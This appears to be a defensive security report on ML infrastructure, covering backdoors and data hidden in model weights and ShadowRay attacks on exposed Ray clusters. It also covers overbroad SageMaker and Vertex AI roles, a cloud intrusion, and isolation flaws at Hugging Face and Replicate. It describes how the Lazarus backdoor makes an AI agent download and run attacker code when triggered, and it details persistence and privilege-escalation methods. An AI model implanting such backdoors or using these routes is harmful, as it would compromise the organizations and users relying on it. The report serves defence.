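- **Quantization**, which stores each weight less precisely, left the objects in the pictures recognizable.
- **Pruning** removed 30% of the weights and some of the colour, but outlines and facial features remained.
- **Fine-tuning** of the pruned model for 20 further rounds added visible noise, though the researchers say the people were still identifiable.

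The paper supports these claims with sample pictures but gives no similarity scores, so it isn't clear how many of the 100 images remained useful. An older method that hides data in the least significant digits of the weights failed completely under the same changes.

The researchers argue that GradLock's weights look statistically normal, based on a comparison of 30 tampered and 30 untampered ResNet-18 models. But on Imagenette, the standard deviation of the weights fell by half, from 0.214 to 0.106, which a defender with enough clean models for comparison might spot. Rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour could make the images hard to locate, but the researchers have not tested this proposed defence.

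### Do people notice altered training code?

The GradLock researchers also gave the toolkit to 30 final-year software students on an information-security course. The students had to train a program to recognize a particular person in photographs, and their marks depended mainly on how well it worked. The malicious code was in a helper file that ran automatically when training began.

Five students (16.7%) tried to inspect the code, and one (3.3%) identified the malicious part with the help of an AI code-review tool. AI review did better here than in Li and colleagues' study, but only one student succeeded with it, and the code was different.

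The paper's headline figure is that 93.3% of participants failed to notice the attack, but if only one of the 30 noticed, it should be 96.7%. The paper also gives 93.3% as the share of students who ran the code without examining it, which conflicts with the five who inspected it, and as the share who submitted the trained model. Only the last use is consistent with the other numbers.

The study shows that students working on a graded assignment with a deadline rarely check the code their teachers give them. The participants had limited experience of deep learning, and the assignment gave them no reason to distrust the toolkit. Professional engineers may behave similarly with a popular library, but the study didn't test them.

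### Changing the weights without any code

An attacker who can overwrite a saved model can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates, without interfering with training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes one such method, called Lazarus. The researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons, which are small units of the network. The model behaved normally in standard safety tests until the trigger appeared, which could be something as ordinary as a change of date.

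The target was an AI agent, a system that carries out commands a model writes. Once triggered, the model wrote a command to download and run the attacker's code, and the agent ran it with its own permissions. A weights-only format doesn't prevent this, because the agent runs the code.

The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, as the thief could in the invented fine-tuning example. The altered model might compromise other machines months later.

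Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it came from. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes across many weights, while an implanted backdoor tends to make large changes to a few. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot suspicious edits, but said reliable detection requires the original weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for this use of AI agents.

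The comparison works best if someone edited the model after training. If malicious code ran during training, the first saved version may already contain the change, which would leave the company with no clean version of its own to compare with.

Further training isn't a dependable way to remove a backdoor either. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier work by Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Adapting a model can even activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in image models that stays inactive until a user customizes the model with a particular low-cost method. The trigger then worked close to 99% of the time on standard tests. Two of the six published defences the researchers tried rated every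 poisoned model as clean because they examined the models before customization.

### Known incidents

All these attacks are laboratory demonstrations. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report a case of their use against a real organization, and Help Net Security writes that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because someone who collects secrets through a model's answers or from a published file may look like an ordinary user.

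The nearest public case involves an insider's alleged disruption of training rather than data smuggled out in a model. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training (Fortune, 2024). The company later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance claimed that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). It said the interference affected a research project but not its official projects or other business. The intern did not immediately respond to questions (Insurance Journal, 2024).

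## Ray clusters exposed to the internet

Ray is an open-source system that runs Python programs, mostly machine-learning work, across many machines. An attacker who finds a Ray cluster that accepts jobs from the internet can submit hostile code to it directly, whereas the LiteLLM attackers had to get theirs into a package that their victims installed.

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which do most of it. An engineer sends a job to the head node, and Ray starts the job's processes on machines with free processors or GPUs. PyPI's description of Ray lists libraries for preparing data and for training, tuning and serving models. Jobs can also consist of ordinary operating-system commands. Anyscale, which develops Ray, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the software's users.

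### Why a stranger's job has the same access as an engineer's

Engineers can submit jobs through Ray's Jobs API, which shares a network port with the dashboard, a web page showing the cluster's activity. Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that open-source Ray had until then enforced no authentication on that port. Anyone who could reach the port could run code on the cluster.

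Ray does not require authentication to submit a job, so a stranger's job runs the same way as an engineer's and can reach the same credentials, files and cloud role.

Many clusters became reachable because of ready-made deployment templates. The company Oligo Security found that these templates often made the dashboard accept connections on every network interface, which exposes it to the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall rule blocks the port. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, see such exposure as the predictable result of software that assumes a trusted network and leaves the operator to provide one. They describe the same pattern in Ollama, a program for running language models, which operators open to the whole network when they follow its instructions for serving several users.

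### The ShadowRay campaign

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had compromised hundreds of Ray clusters containing thousands of servers, and named the campaign ShadowRay. The earliest evidence was a reverse shell that a job had opened on September 5, 2023, nearly three months before the weakness became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

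The researchers could reconstruct much of this because Ray's dashboard displays past jobs, including the commands the attackers had run. Any other intruder could have seen the same commands.

Most of the compromised clusters had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo valued the machines that attackers might have taken over at almost a billion dollars, based on cloud rental prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine. This estimate covers the price of the hardware, not the attackers' income or the victims' losses.

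The credentials were the kind any training job might hold. On one machine, the Ray process's environment contained keys for OpenAI, Stripe (payments), Slack (messaging) and a database. Other machines held Hugging Face tokens that could be used to overwrite models, or private SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote machines. In at least one cluster, the software that manages Ray had administrator rights over Kubernetes. The job history also showed that attackers had repeatedly read the machines' password hashes, from which they could try to recover the passwords.

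### ShadowRay 2.0

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a later campaign by different attackers, who used the name IronErn440. Oligo noticed the campaign in early November 2025 and thinks it may have begun in September 2024.

The attackers found clusters by sending a small test job to addresses across the internet. Any machine that ran the job contacted an outside server that the attackers were watching, which showed them that it would accept their jobs. The attackers then submitted a full job to those machines. Compromised clusters also sent test jobs to other clusters, which let the campaign spread like a worm.

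Spreading inside a cluster was even easier. The hostile job got a list of working machines from Ray and used Ray's scheduler to run code on each of them. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

Attackers again used the clusters mainly to mine cryptocurrency, and they preferred those with Nvidia's expensive A100 GPUs. Several groups competed for the same machines and shut down each other's miners, sometimes along with the owner's work. The attackers also ran a tool that tries to overwhelm websites with connections. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory, so operators should also check GPU usage with a tool outside Ray.

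The attackers stole credentials that gave full control of a company's production database. They could also reach another victim's network drive, which held 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that these files would expand to petabytes, which is probably a mistake because it would require compression by a factor of more than 4,000.

They also conclude that the attackers used a language model to write some of their code, because it contained needless explanations and comments. This is plausible, though human programmers write needless comments too.

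### How the intruders kept access

A reverse shell lasts only as long as its process. One that Lumelsky and Elbaz observed stayed open for 22 hours. The attackers used four other methods to stay longer:

- **A scheduled task** downloaded and ran the attackers' latest script every 15 minutes.
- **Background services** restarted the malware.
- **Changes to a shell startup file** ran it again when someone opened a command line.
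- **An added SSH key** let the attackers log in directly as the machine's administrator.

If an operator deleted only the miner, a scheduled task could restart it within 15 minutes. Closing the Ray port would not have prevented this, because the task made outgoing connections and did not need a new Ray job.

Taking down the attackers' accounts also had a limited effect. GitLab removed the scripts it hosted for them on November 5, but they had a replacement on GitHub by November 10. When GitHub blocked that on November 17, they opened another within two hours. The SSH key they had added did not depend on an outside account, so it would have kept working throughout.

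Deleting the machine and its disks removes all four footholds, but it doesn't revoke stolen SSH keys. In 2024, Oligo Security found private keys that could be used to log in to other machines built from the same image. If the owner rebuilds a machine from that image without changing the key, the thief can log in to the new one.

### What researchers saw and what was only possible

| Target | Observed | Possible, but not shown |
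|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Mining, and a tool for attacking websites | |
| Credentials | Theft of database credentials and reading of password hashes; many other keys exposed | Use of the exposed keys to drain OpenAI or Stripe accounts |
| Company data | Source code, datasets and user requests within the intruders' reach | Copying of whole databases |
| Models | Model files within the intruders' reach | Theft of models, or changes to training, weights or answers |

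Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* said that the 2024 attacks had led to "manipulated models", but Oligo Security had claimed only that an attacker could affect a model or change customers' requests and answers.

Neither Oligo report describes an attacker changing a model, and miners have little to gain from doing so. But neither report describes comparing a victim's weights with a clean copy, so the researchers might have missed a change. The owner of a cluster that was exposed for months has reason to make that comparison.

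### Feature or vulnerability

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five weaknesses in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1. It disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which concerns the unprotected Jobs API. According to TechTarget, Anyscale called the behaviour a feature that required no fix.

Anyscale held that Ray exists to run the code people send it. Ray's documentation required users to keep clusters on a trusted network and to enforce isolation outside Ray. Anyscale therefore regarded a cluster open to the internet as the user's mistake, and called such clusters "misconfigured" when it responded to Oligo's evidence. It released a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed. It accepted that Ray should eventually have authentication, but thought this would be complicated to add and likely to break existing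 installations.

A Bishop Fox researcher said in Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* that an attack required only network access and basic Python. Oligo pointed out that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged the setting that opened the dashboard to every network. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not known that the dashboard included a Jobs API.

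Anyscale was right that running submitted code isn't a flaw in itself. SSH also runs the commands it receives, but it authenticates the sender first. The disagreement was over whether Ray or the surrounding network should do this. Anyscale's hosted version of Ray already required authentication, so the company saw the need for it at least in services that face the internet. Once thousands of open-source clusters were also exposed to the internet, a warning in the documentation was not enough.

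Many security scanners ignore vulnerabilities labelled "disputed", as this one was. Google's open-source vulnerability database, OSV, did not include it when Oligo checked in 2024. In October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) listed its severity as 9.8 out of 10 and still marked it as disputed. The entry names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, although later versions also accepted jobs without authentication by default. A scanner that relies on those version numbers could therefore miss an exposed cluster running a later version.

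A private network doesn't always protect Ray either. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reported in August 2026 that, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attackers were exploiting a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593. The attack can start when a developer running Ray visits a malicious website in Firefox or Safari. The site makes the browser send requests to the Ray service on the developer's machine, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop the attack. Ray version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw.

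### Authentication arrives, but mostly switched off

Version 2.52 also introduced token authentication, which Anyscale announced in November 2025. When it is on, Ray rejects requests that don't carry the cluster's token. Saglam called the feature "opt-out", which would mean it was on by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* found that it was off by default, and Ray's *Token Authentication* still gave "disabled" as the default in spring 2026.

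VulnCheck's finding briefly had its own CVE number. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE Program withdrew it because the default was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model, and because it conflicted with the disputed entry from 2023. The argument over responsibility ended much as it had two years earlier, although Ray now had authentication that users could turn on.

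The default has since begun to change, according to Ray's documentation.

| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Not available |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On by default for new local clusters that a Python script starts; a head node started from the command line uses it only if a token already exists |
| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

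On November 29, 2026, the newest version of Ray on PyPI was 2.60.1, which does not turn authentication on by default for clusters of several machines, where one intrusion can do the most damage. In 2.61, a head node will not start without a token. Administrators will still be able to switch authentication off, but according to Ray's development documentation, they will get a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

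Old versions will stay in use for some time. According to pepy.tech's *ray* page, versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up over half of downloads in the quarter to October 22, 2026. Version 2.59 had been out for only 20 days by then, and the count includes automated builds, so it is a poor measure of how quickly people are upgrading. Those older installations run without authentication unless someone turned it on.

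Token authentication blocks people who don't have the token, but it doesn't limit what an accepted job can do. All the cluster's machines and users share one token, which never expires. By default, Ray stores it in a plain-text file that malicious code inside a legitimate job may be able to read. Ordinary HTTP connections also transmit the token unencrypted, so Ray's developers advise against exposing even an authenticated cluster to the internet without encryption.

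Kubernetes users have more options. The software that manages Ray on Kubernetes can generate and distribute a random token, according to Ray's Kubernetes guide. Chen, Jiang and colleagues describe newer releases that support network rules, encrypted connections in which both sides prove their identity, and logins based on Kubernetes permissions. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform enforces a controlled network around Ray clusters by default.

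### How many clusters are exposed

The published counts of exposed Ray servers differ too much to be counts of the same thing. In the week when Oligo wrote of thousands of exposed servers, *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 315. Censys found a login page on 77% of them. Open-source Ray had no login of its own at the time, so some of the 315 may have been behind a protective proxy.

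In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz gave two counts of Ray servers exposed to the internet, over 200,000 and over 230,000, based on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. In one place they describe the growth as tenfold, but growth from their starting point of a "few thousand" would be much larger. They note that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

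These appear to be the latest public figures for Ray alone. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a count of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, but that count covers 15 frameworks, so it can't be used as a 2026 figure for Ray.

An internet scan can show that an address gave a Ray-like response at a certain time. It can't reliably identify honeypots, because a good honeypot gives the same responses as a real server. Hammouchi and Lenzini built theirs to imitate other AI services in this way. The publicity around ShadowRay may well have led researchers to set up Ray honeypots, which would account for some of the growth, though nobody has published how much.

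Censys could not determine the Ray versions from outside. Even a genuine dashboard may require a login, and the only certain way to find out whether it accepts a stranger's job is to submit one, which means running code on someone else's machine. The number of addresses also does not show how many machines are at risk, since one address can lead to a laptop or to a cluster of a thousand servers.

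A cluster's owner can use Ray's port checker to test whether an outside server can connect to the cluster, although the checker can give false alarms. If the cluster was open, its job history may show who else found it.

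## Cloud roles given to managed training and inference jobs

A company that doesn't want to run and protect its own cluster can use a managed service, such as Amazon's SageMaker or Google's Vertex AI. The provider starts the machines, runs the company's notebook, training job or model, and rejects unauthorized requests. The job needs to read datasets and save results, so the provider gives it a cloud role. Several research teams have found that the default roles on both platforms allowed far more than the jobs needed.

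### How the provider lends the role

On SageMaker, an administrator creates an execution role with two policies. One lists what the role permits, and the other names SageMaker as a service that may use it. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* explains that a user who names the role in a training request needs a separate permission to "pass" it to SageMaker, which then assumes the role for the job. Notebooks and shared workspaces get their roles in a similar way, and several users can share one role.

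Permission to pass a role to a job can give users access that their own permissions don't. For example, a user who can't read the payroll files can start a job whose role can, and have the job read them. AWS says its managed policy AmazonSageMakerFullAccess lets its holder pass any role in the account to SageMaker, although this works only for roles whose trust policies allow SageMaker to assume them.

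By default, Vertex AI, which Google now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, runs a training job as a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its service can work inside the customer's project. A project is the unit in which Google Cloud groups resources and permissions. Google Cloud says the platform signs the training code in automatically, so the engineer doesn't have to set any environment variables.

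Both arrangements improve security by removing the stored key, but hostile code in the job can still get the role's credentials from the metadata service or a similar source and use them to do anything the role permits. The provider's logs record the role as the origin of each request, regardless of which code made it.

### A deployed model that could copy the others

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, from November 2024, describes two attacks on Vertex AI, which the researchers tried in their own test project. The first needed only permission to create a custom training job. The researchers supplied a container image that gave them a command line inside the job, where they could act as the service agent. The agent could create storage buckets, read, write to or delete any bucket in the project, and access every table in BigQuery, Google's service for analyzing large datasets.

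In the second attack, the hostile code came with a model, which a data scientist might download from a public hub and deploy without knowing what it contains. Vertex AI runs deployed models in a tenant project, a separate project that Google manages for the customer. The model's container runs there under an account meant for serving predictions.

That account had read-only access. The researchers tried and failed to create, change and delete resources in the tenant project. But read access was enough to copy the container images of every model deployed from the customer's project, including models that other teams had deployed.

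The researchers also copied adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's web console had disabled the export button for these models, but code inside a neighbouring model could still download them. An adapter can be worth more to a thief than the original model, which may be public, because it contains the results of training on the company's own data.

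Google told Unit 42 that it had fixed both problems. *ModeLeak* doesn't describe the fixes in detail, and later findings suggest that the fixes didn't narrow the accounts' permissions much.

### The same prediction account in 2026

In June 2026, Unit 42 published another attack that reached the prediction account. This time the attacker needed only their own Google Cloud project and the name of the victim's project, not access to it.

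When a developer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's Python library for Vertex AI chose a temporary one with a predictable name. An attacker could create a bucket with that name first. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, and sent the model there. The attacker's software could then replace the file before Vertex AI read it. In the researchers' test, the replacement was in place 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Vertex AI read it about a second later.

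The replacement file used a pickle-based format, so it ran code when the serving container loaded it. That code obtained the prediction account's credentials and sent them to the researchers, who could then read the models of other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. In the victim's own project, they could list the names of BigQuery datasets and tables and see who had access to each dataset, though they don't report reading the tables' contents.

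Google gave the report its highest severity rating and released two fixes, on March 31 and April 15, 2026. The first added a random part to the bucket's name, and the second made the library check who owned the bucket. Developers need version 1.148.0 or later to get both fixes. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

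Both fixes protect the upload. Unit 42 describes no change to what the prediction account can read, so a malicious model that a developer downloads from a hub and deploys might still be able to copy other models.

The documentation gives customers little help in judging this. Google Cloud says that the prediction account can read the files of the model it serves and that customers should not "rely on" any other permission. This describes the minimum programmers can expect, not everything the account can do. Customers can't change the account's permissions, so to limit those of a deployed model, they have to create their own account and choose it when they deploy.

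### From read-only user to administrator of the machine

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), written for the security company XM Cyber, examined two other parts of Vertex AI. One was Google's managed version of Ray. Google gives the head node of a Ray cluster the same service agent that *ModeLeak* used in its first attack.

A user with the Vertex AI Viewer role, which people would reasonably assume is read-only, could open the cluster's page in Google's web console and click a link to a command line with full control of the head node. The user could then obtain the service agent's credentials and use them to read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data. Every step used a feature that Google provided, so no exploit was needed.

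The service agent's role also allowed it to obtain credentials for other accounts in the project. Those requests failed because its token was valid only for certain Google services, which did not include the one that manages accounts and permissions. The token's restriction therefore prevented some of the damage that the broad role would have allowed.

The other target was Agent Engine, which hosts AI agents that can call any Python code as a tool. The researchers started with permission to update an existing agent and hid their code in a currency-conversion tool. When someone asked a question that led the agent to call the tool, the code ran and obtained the credentials of the agent's default account. That account could read every chat session in the project, the agents' stored memories and the storage buckets.

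Google replied that both services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team. The reply is easier to defend for Agent Engine than for Ray, because anyone allowed to update an agent has to supply code for it to run. A Ray user with the Viewer role does not need to supply code, and an administrator who grants that role is unlikely to realize that it includes write access to the company's data.

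In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported similarly excessive permissions in Agent Engine. The researchers deployed a malicious agent and used its default account to read all the storage buckets in the project. The account could also download container images from Google's private repositories, which contained the company's own code for running agents. Google told the researchers that the account could not alter those images, so an attacker could not have used them to infect other customers.

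The agent's token was also valid for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not change which services it covered. By default, the account had no permission to read anyone's mail or files, so the researchers gained nothing from this wider access. If an administrator later granted such a permission, hostile code in the agent would have it too.

Google responded to Unit 42 by documenting more clearly which accounts Vertex AI uses and recommending that customers replace the default account with one of their own. It also changed how its development kit deploys agents. The recommendation is sound, but customers have to make the switch themselves, and a company that accepts the defaults may not know that the default account exists.

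Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom accounts for each service in each region of a project, so a company with many teams may have to share them or split its work across projects. Batch inference, in which a model processes a large set of inputs in one job, uses Google's service agent to access storage and BigQuery even when the customer has chosen a custom account.

### SageMaker: write access to storage as a way to run code

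Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) examined the roles that AWS created when a customer set up a service in the quickest way. SageMaker's default role had excessive access to storage, since it could list, read and write every bucket in the account. With such a role, the hostile library in the invented fine-tuning example could have reached every department's files instead of one bucket.

Some AWS services keep scripts and templates in storage buckets and later run them under their own roles. Anyone who can change one of these files can therefore run instructions with that service's permissions.

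The researchers demonstrated this with a malicious Hugging Face model that included a Python file SageMaker runs automatically when it loads a model and when it makes predictions. Turning off "trust remote code" did not stop the file from running, because that option belongs to Hugging Face's library and SageMaker runs the file itself. The model's code looked for the buckets used by Glue, Amazon's data preparation service, and added a few malicious lines to the scripts there. When Glue next ran one of the scripts, those lines could steal the credentials of Glue's role.

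Glue's default role could also write to every bucket in the account. Aqua Security's researchers describe how someone with access to Glue could watch for CloudFormation templates, the written descriptions from which AWS sets up cloud resources, and add an administrator role to one before a colleague used it. The attack works only if the colleague has permission to create roles. They considered it more realistic for an insider than for an outsider.

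AWS told the researchers that SageMaker and Glue were "operating as expected", but it also narrowed the default roles and emailed customers whose existing roles needed attention. Those existing roles remained broad until customers narrowed them.

Even with the narrower default, an attacker may still be able to reach Glue. According to AWS's *What are the minimum permissions that I need for Amazon SageMaker?*, the console adds AmazonSageMakerFullAccess to new execution roles. AWS says this policy allows certain storage actions only where the bucket or file name includes "sagemaker" or "aws-glue". The names of Glue's standard buckets, which Aqua Security's malicious model altered, begin with "aws-glue". The documentation's wording suggests that a new role can still write to these buckets but can no longer access CloudFormation's templates. Companies that use both services may want to test this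 in their own accounts.

AWS calls the policy's permissions "fairly broad" and says they cover anything a user might want to do in SageMaker. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* adds that they also include access to Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs on demand. AWS's documentation shows how to replace the policy with one that names particular buckets.

Ray had the same weakness when customers ran it on AWS. Its setup tool created a role with full access to storage, so an intruder who entered an open Ray cluster through its Jobs API could have reached every bucket in the owner's account. Aqua Security had received no reply from Ray's security team when it published its findings.

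### Three flaws in SageMaker's signatures

A company can also protect saved files by having software check their signatures before running them. SageMaker's Python library does this for models and functions that it stores in buckets, but AWS disclosed in 2026 that the check could fail. GCVE's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records the first of three related disclosures. The others are AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) and AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026).

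The library used the same secret key to create and check signatures, so anyone who could read the key could forge a signature. SageMaker returned the key unencrypted in response to requests for details of a job, model or pipeline. A colleague with permission to view those details could therefore copy it.

| Disclosed in 2026 | What an attacker needed | Where the attacker's code would run | Fixed in |
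|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Permission to view a training job's details and to change files in its output folder | The next run of the training job | 2.256.0 and 3.2.0 |
| May 14 | Permission to view a model's details and to change its files | The containers that serve the model | 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 |
| September 1 | Permission to view a pipeline's definition and to change its files | Another user's pipeline | 2.256.0 and 3.11.0 |

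The May bulletin also covers a component that loaded pickle files without checking signatures. An attacker needed only write access to the model's files to exploit it.

In each case, the code would have run with the role of the job it entered, which could be much more powerful than the attacker's own. AWS doesn't mention any real attacks. For the September flaw, the newer version of the library uses a pair of keys, so the stored key can check signatures but can't create them. The older version stopped storing the key.

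Even after installing the new library, owners may need to rebuild models made with an affected version, because those models may keep their exposed keys until then. Owners must also re-register many existing pipelines. For customers who can't upgrade at once, AWS suggests restricting who may view pipeline definitions and giving each user a separate storage location. Separate locations would also help against similar flaws in future, because an attacker who can forge a signature would still need permission to write the file.

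### UNC6426: administrator rights in under three days

Vertex AI and SageMaker both give jobs their roles through credentials that expire. Expiry gives little protection when the role has broad permissions, as a 2025 intrusion against an unnamed victim shows. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the intrusion, which Google's incident-response company Mandiant investigated. The attackers got in through Nx, a general tool for JavaScript developers.

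On August 24, 2025, an unidentified group added credential-stealing code to Nx. Later, an employee at the victim company opened a code editor whose Nx plug-in updated itself and ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and uploaded it to a public GitHub repository. The same day, someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub account.

Two days after the theft, an intruder Google calls UNC6426 began searching the company's build systems and obtained the credentials of an automated GitHub account. On the third day, the intruder used that account to reach AWS.

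The company had followed the usual advice for this connection and stored no permanent AWS key on GitHub. When its release pipeline needed to change something in AWS, GitHub confirmed the pipeline's identity to AWS, which then issued temporary credentials for a role. UNC6426 started the same exchange from a genuine account, so AWS issued the credentials as designed. The attacker in October's LiteLLM compromise obtained a short-lived publishing token in much the same way.

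The role was meant to let the pipeline set up resources through CloudFormation, and its permissions included creating new roles. Less than 72 hours after the theft of the employee's token, UNC6426 submitted a template containing only a new role with full administrator rights.

The intruder then read files in the company's storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. The company's internal code repositories also became public. The company noticed the activity three days after the first compromise and quickly removed the intruder's access, but much of the damage had already been done.

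### Role scope and token lifetime

Google Cloud doesn't say how long the temporary credentials lasted, but a limit of fifteen minutes instead of an hour probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. UNC6426 needed them for only one request, which created an administrator role with no expiry date. The intruder could therefore continue after the temporary credentials expired.

Short credential lifetimes protect against a thief who acts long after the theft, such as someone going through the archive from the March LiteLLM attack months later. They protect much less against a thief who acts immediately, as the March malware did, or whose code is still running in the job.

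The scope of a role limits what a thief can do with its credentials. A company can lose its servers, its data and control of its account to someone who steals administrator credentials that last only an hour, while a permanent key that can read only one bucket exposes just that bucket, even if it may be open to misuse for years. It makes sense to limit both permissions and lifetime, but a team with time for only one improvement to an already temporary role should narrow its permissions first.

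Some permissions are especially risky because they let the holder obtain more permissions. Google Cloud advises companies not to give a pipeline's role permanent permission to create other roles. If the pipeline occasionally needs to create one, a second person can approve the permission for a limited time. Google Cloud also suggests that a pipeline that only updates existing resources should not be able to create new groups of them. This is a weaker safeguard by itself, because a pipeline that can create roles can also add one by updating an existing group.

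A training job that can write to a bucket from which another service takes its scripts can change those scripts and so use that service's permissions. A reviewer who looks only for words such as "administrator" in the job's permissions would miss this. The reviewer also has to know which programs read each bucket and which role they use to run the files they find there.

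## Inference servers and gateways whose answers can be altered

An attacker can change the answers users receive from a model without touching its training or weights. Each answer passes through several programs between the model and the user, and some of them can rewrite it. The model files still match the originals, so the checkpoint comparison that Microsoft recommends would not detect the change.

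### The path of a request

Suppose a customer of the company in the invented fine-tuning example asks the new model about a late delivery. The company's application sends the question to an AI gateway, which checks the application's key, picks a model and passes the question on. If the model runs on a shared hosting platform, the question then waits in a queue until a machine is free. An inference server, the program that loads the model and does the calculations, takes the question and produces an answer, which goes back to the customer.

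| Stage | What someone with access could read | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Questions and answers from every application that uses it, and the provider keys | Questions, the choice of model, and answers |
| Queue | Waiting requests from every customer who shares it | Questions, and where the platform sends the result |
| Inference server | Questions for its models, and the weights | Answers, and the weights in memory |
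| Host machine | The contents of every container on it | The contents of every container on it |

Encrypted connections protect a question while it travels between two of these stages. But the gateway and the inference server need the readable text to work, so encryption doesn't protect against someone who controls either of them.

An altered answer can mislead a person who reads it. The danger is greater if the answer goes to an AI agent, because the answer may contain a tool call, which is a structured instruction to run a command or open a file. Someone who can insert a tool call can do whatever the agent is allowed to do.

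### An uploaded model inside Hugging Face's shared service

Hosting platforms run models from many customers, called tenants, on the same machines, and have to keep one tenant's code away from another's data. In 2024, researchers at Wiz uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face to test how well it did this.

The model was a copy of GPT-2 in pickle format, with added code that ran when Hugging Face's Inference API loaded it. This service, which lets people try out models from the hub, ran pickle files even if Hugging Face's scanners had labelled them dangerous. The researchers' code also took over the functions that handled the model's results, so the model answered ordinary questions normally but ran an operating-system command when a question contained a chosen keyword.

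The model ran in a Kubernetes pod on AWS. From the pod, the researchers could reach the host machine's metadata service and obtain the machine's cloud role. They used the role to get a Kubernetes credential meant for the machine, then used that credential to list the cluster's pods and read secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' models, but did not describe opening any.

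The researchers found another problem in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI applications. The step that built an application was not well isolated, although the running application was. From the build step, they could reach an internal registry of many customers' container images and could have overwritten any image in it. An attacker who replaced an image could have controlled everything the application later showed its users, including the model's answers.

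Wiz recommended blocking pods from reaching the metadata service and requiring authentication for the internal registry. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and had separated and strengthened the areas where models run, but it didn't say which change fixed which issue. It continued to support pickle because many people still used the format, though it urged them to switch to safetensors. Hugging Face was also using Wiz's products by then, so the two companies' accounts aren't independent.

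### Replicate's shared queue

At Replicate, another hosting platform, the researchers showed that they could alter a model's output after the model had produced it. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how they uploaded a container with malicious code and started it through Replicate's ordinary interface.

Replicate had made it hard for the container to break out to its host and had given it no service account token for contacting the Kubernetes cluster. But containers in the same pod share a network, and another container in the pod had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue that served many customers.

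The researchers didn't have the queue's password, but they could send instructions through the neighbour's already authenticated connection. Each waiting request contained the user's input and the address to notify about the result. They planned their test around a request from a second account of their own. They changed the address so that the platform sent the input and output to a server they controlled, and showed that this server could alter the output.

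The model worked correctly throughout, so its owner could have tested it thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024) explains that the neighbouring container held a trusted program called the director, which controls what the model does. The attack was possible because the model's container had privileged access to the network it shared with the director, and because the director's traffic to the rest of Replicate was unencrypted.

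Replicate had known the traffic was unencrypted, but thought it had time to fix this because network isolation would keep models away from the traffic. It had missed that the two containers shared a network.

On February 2, 2024, Replicate removed the privileged network access from all model containers. Wiz had suggested this change less than 24 hours earlier and had first reported the problem just over two weeks earlier. Since February 20, Replicate has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods. Either change would have stopped this attack. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that anyone except the researchers had known about it.

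### From a container to its host

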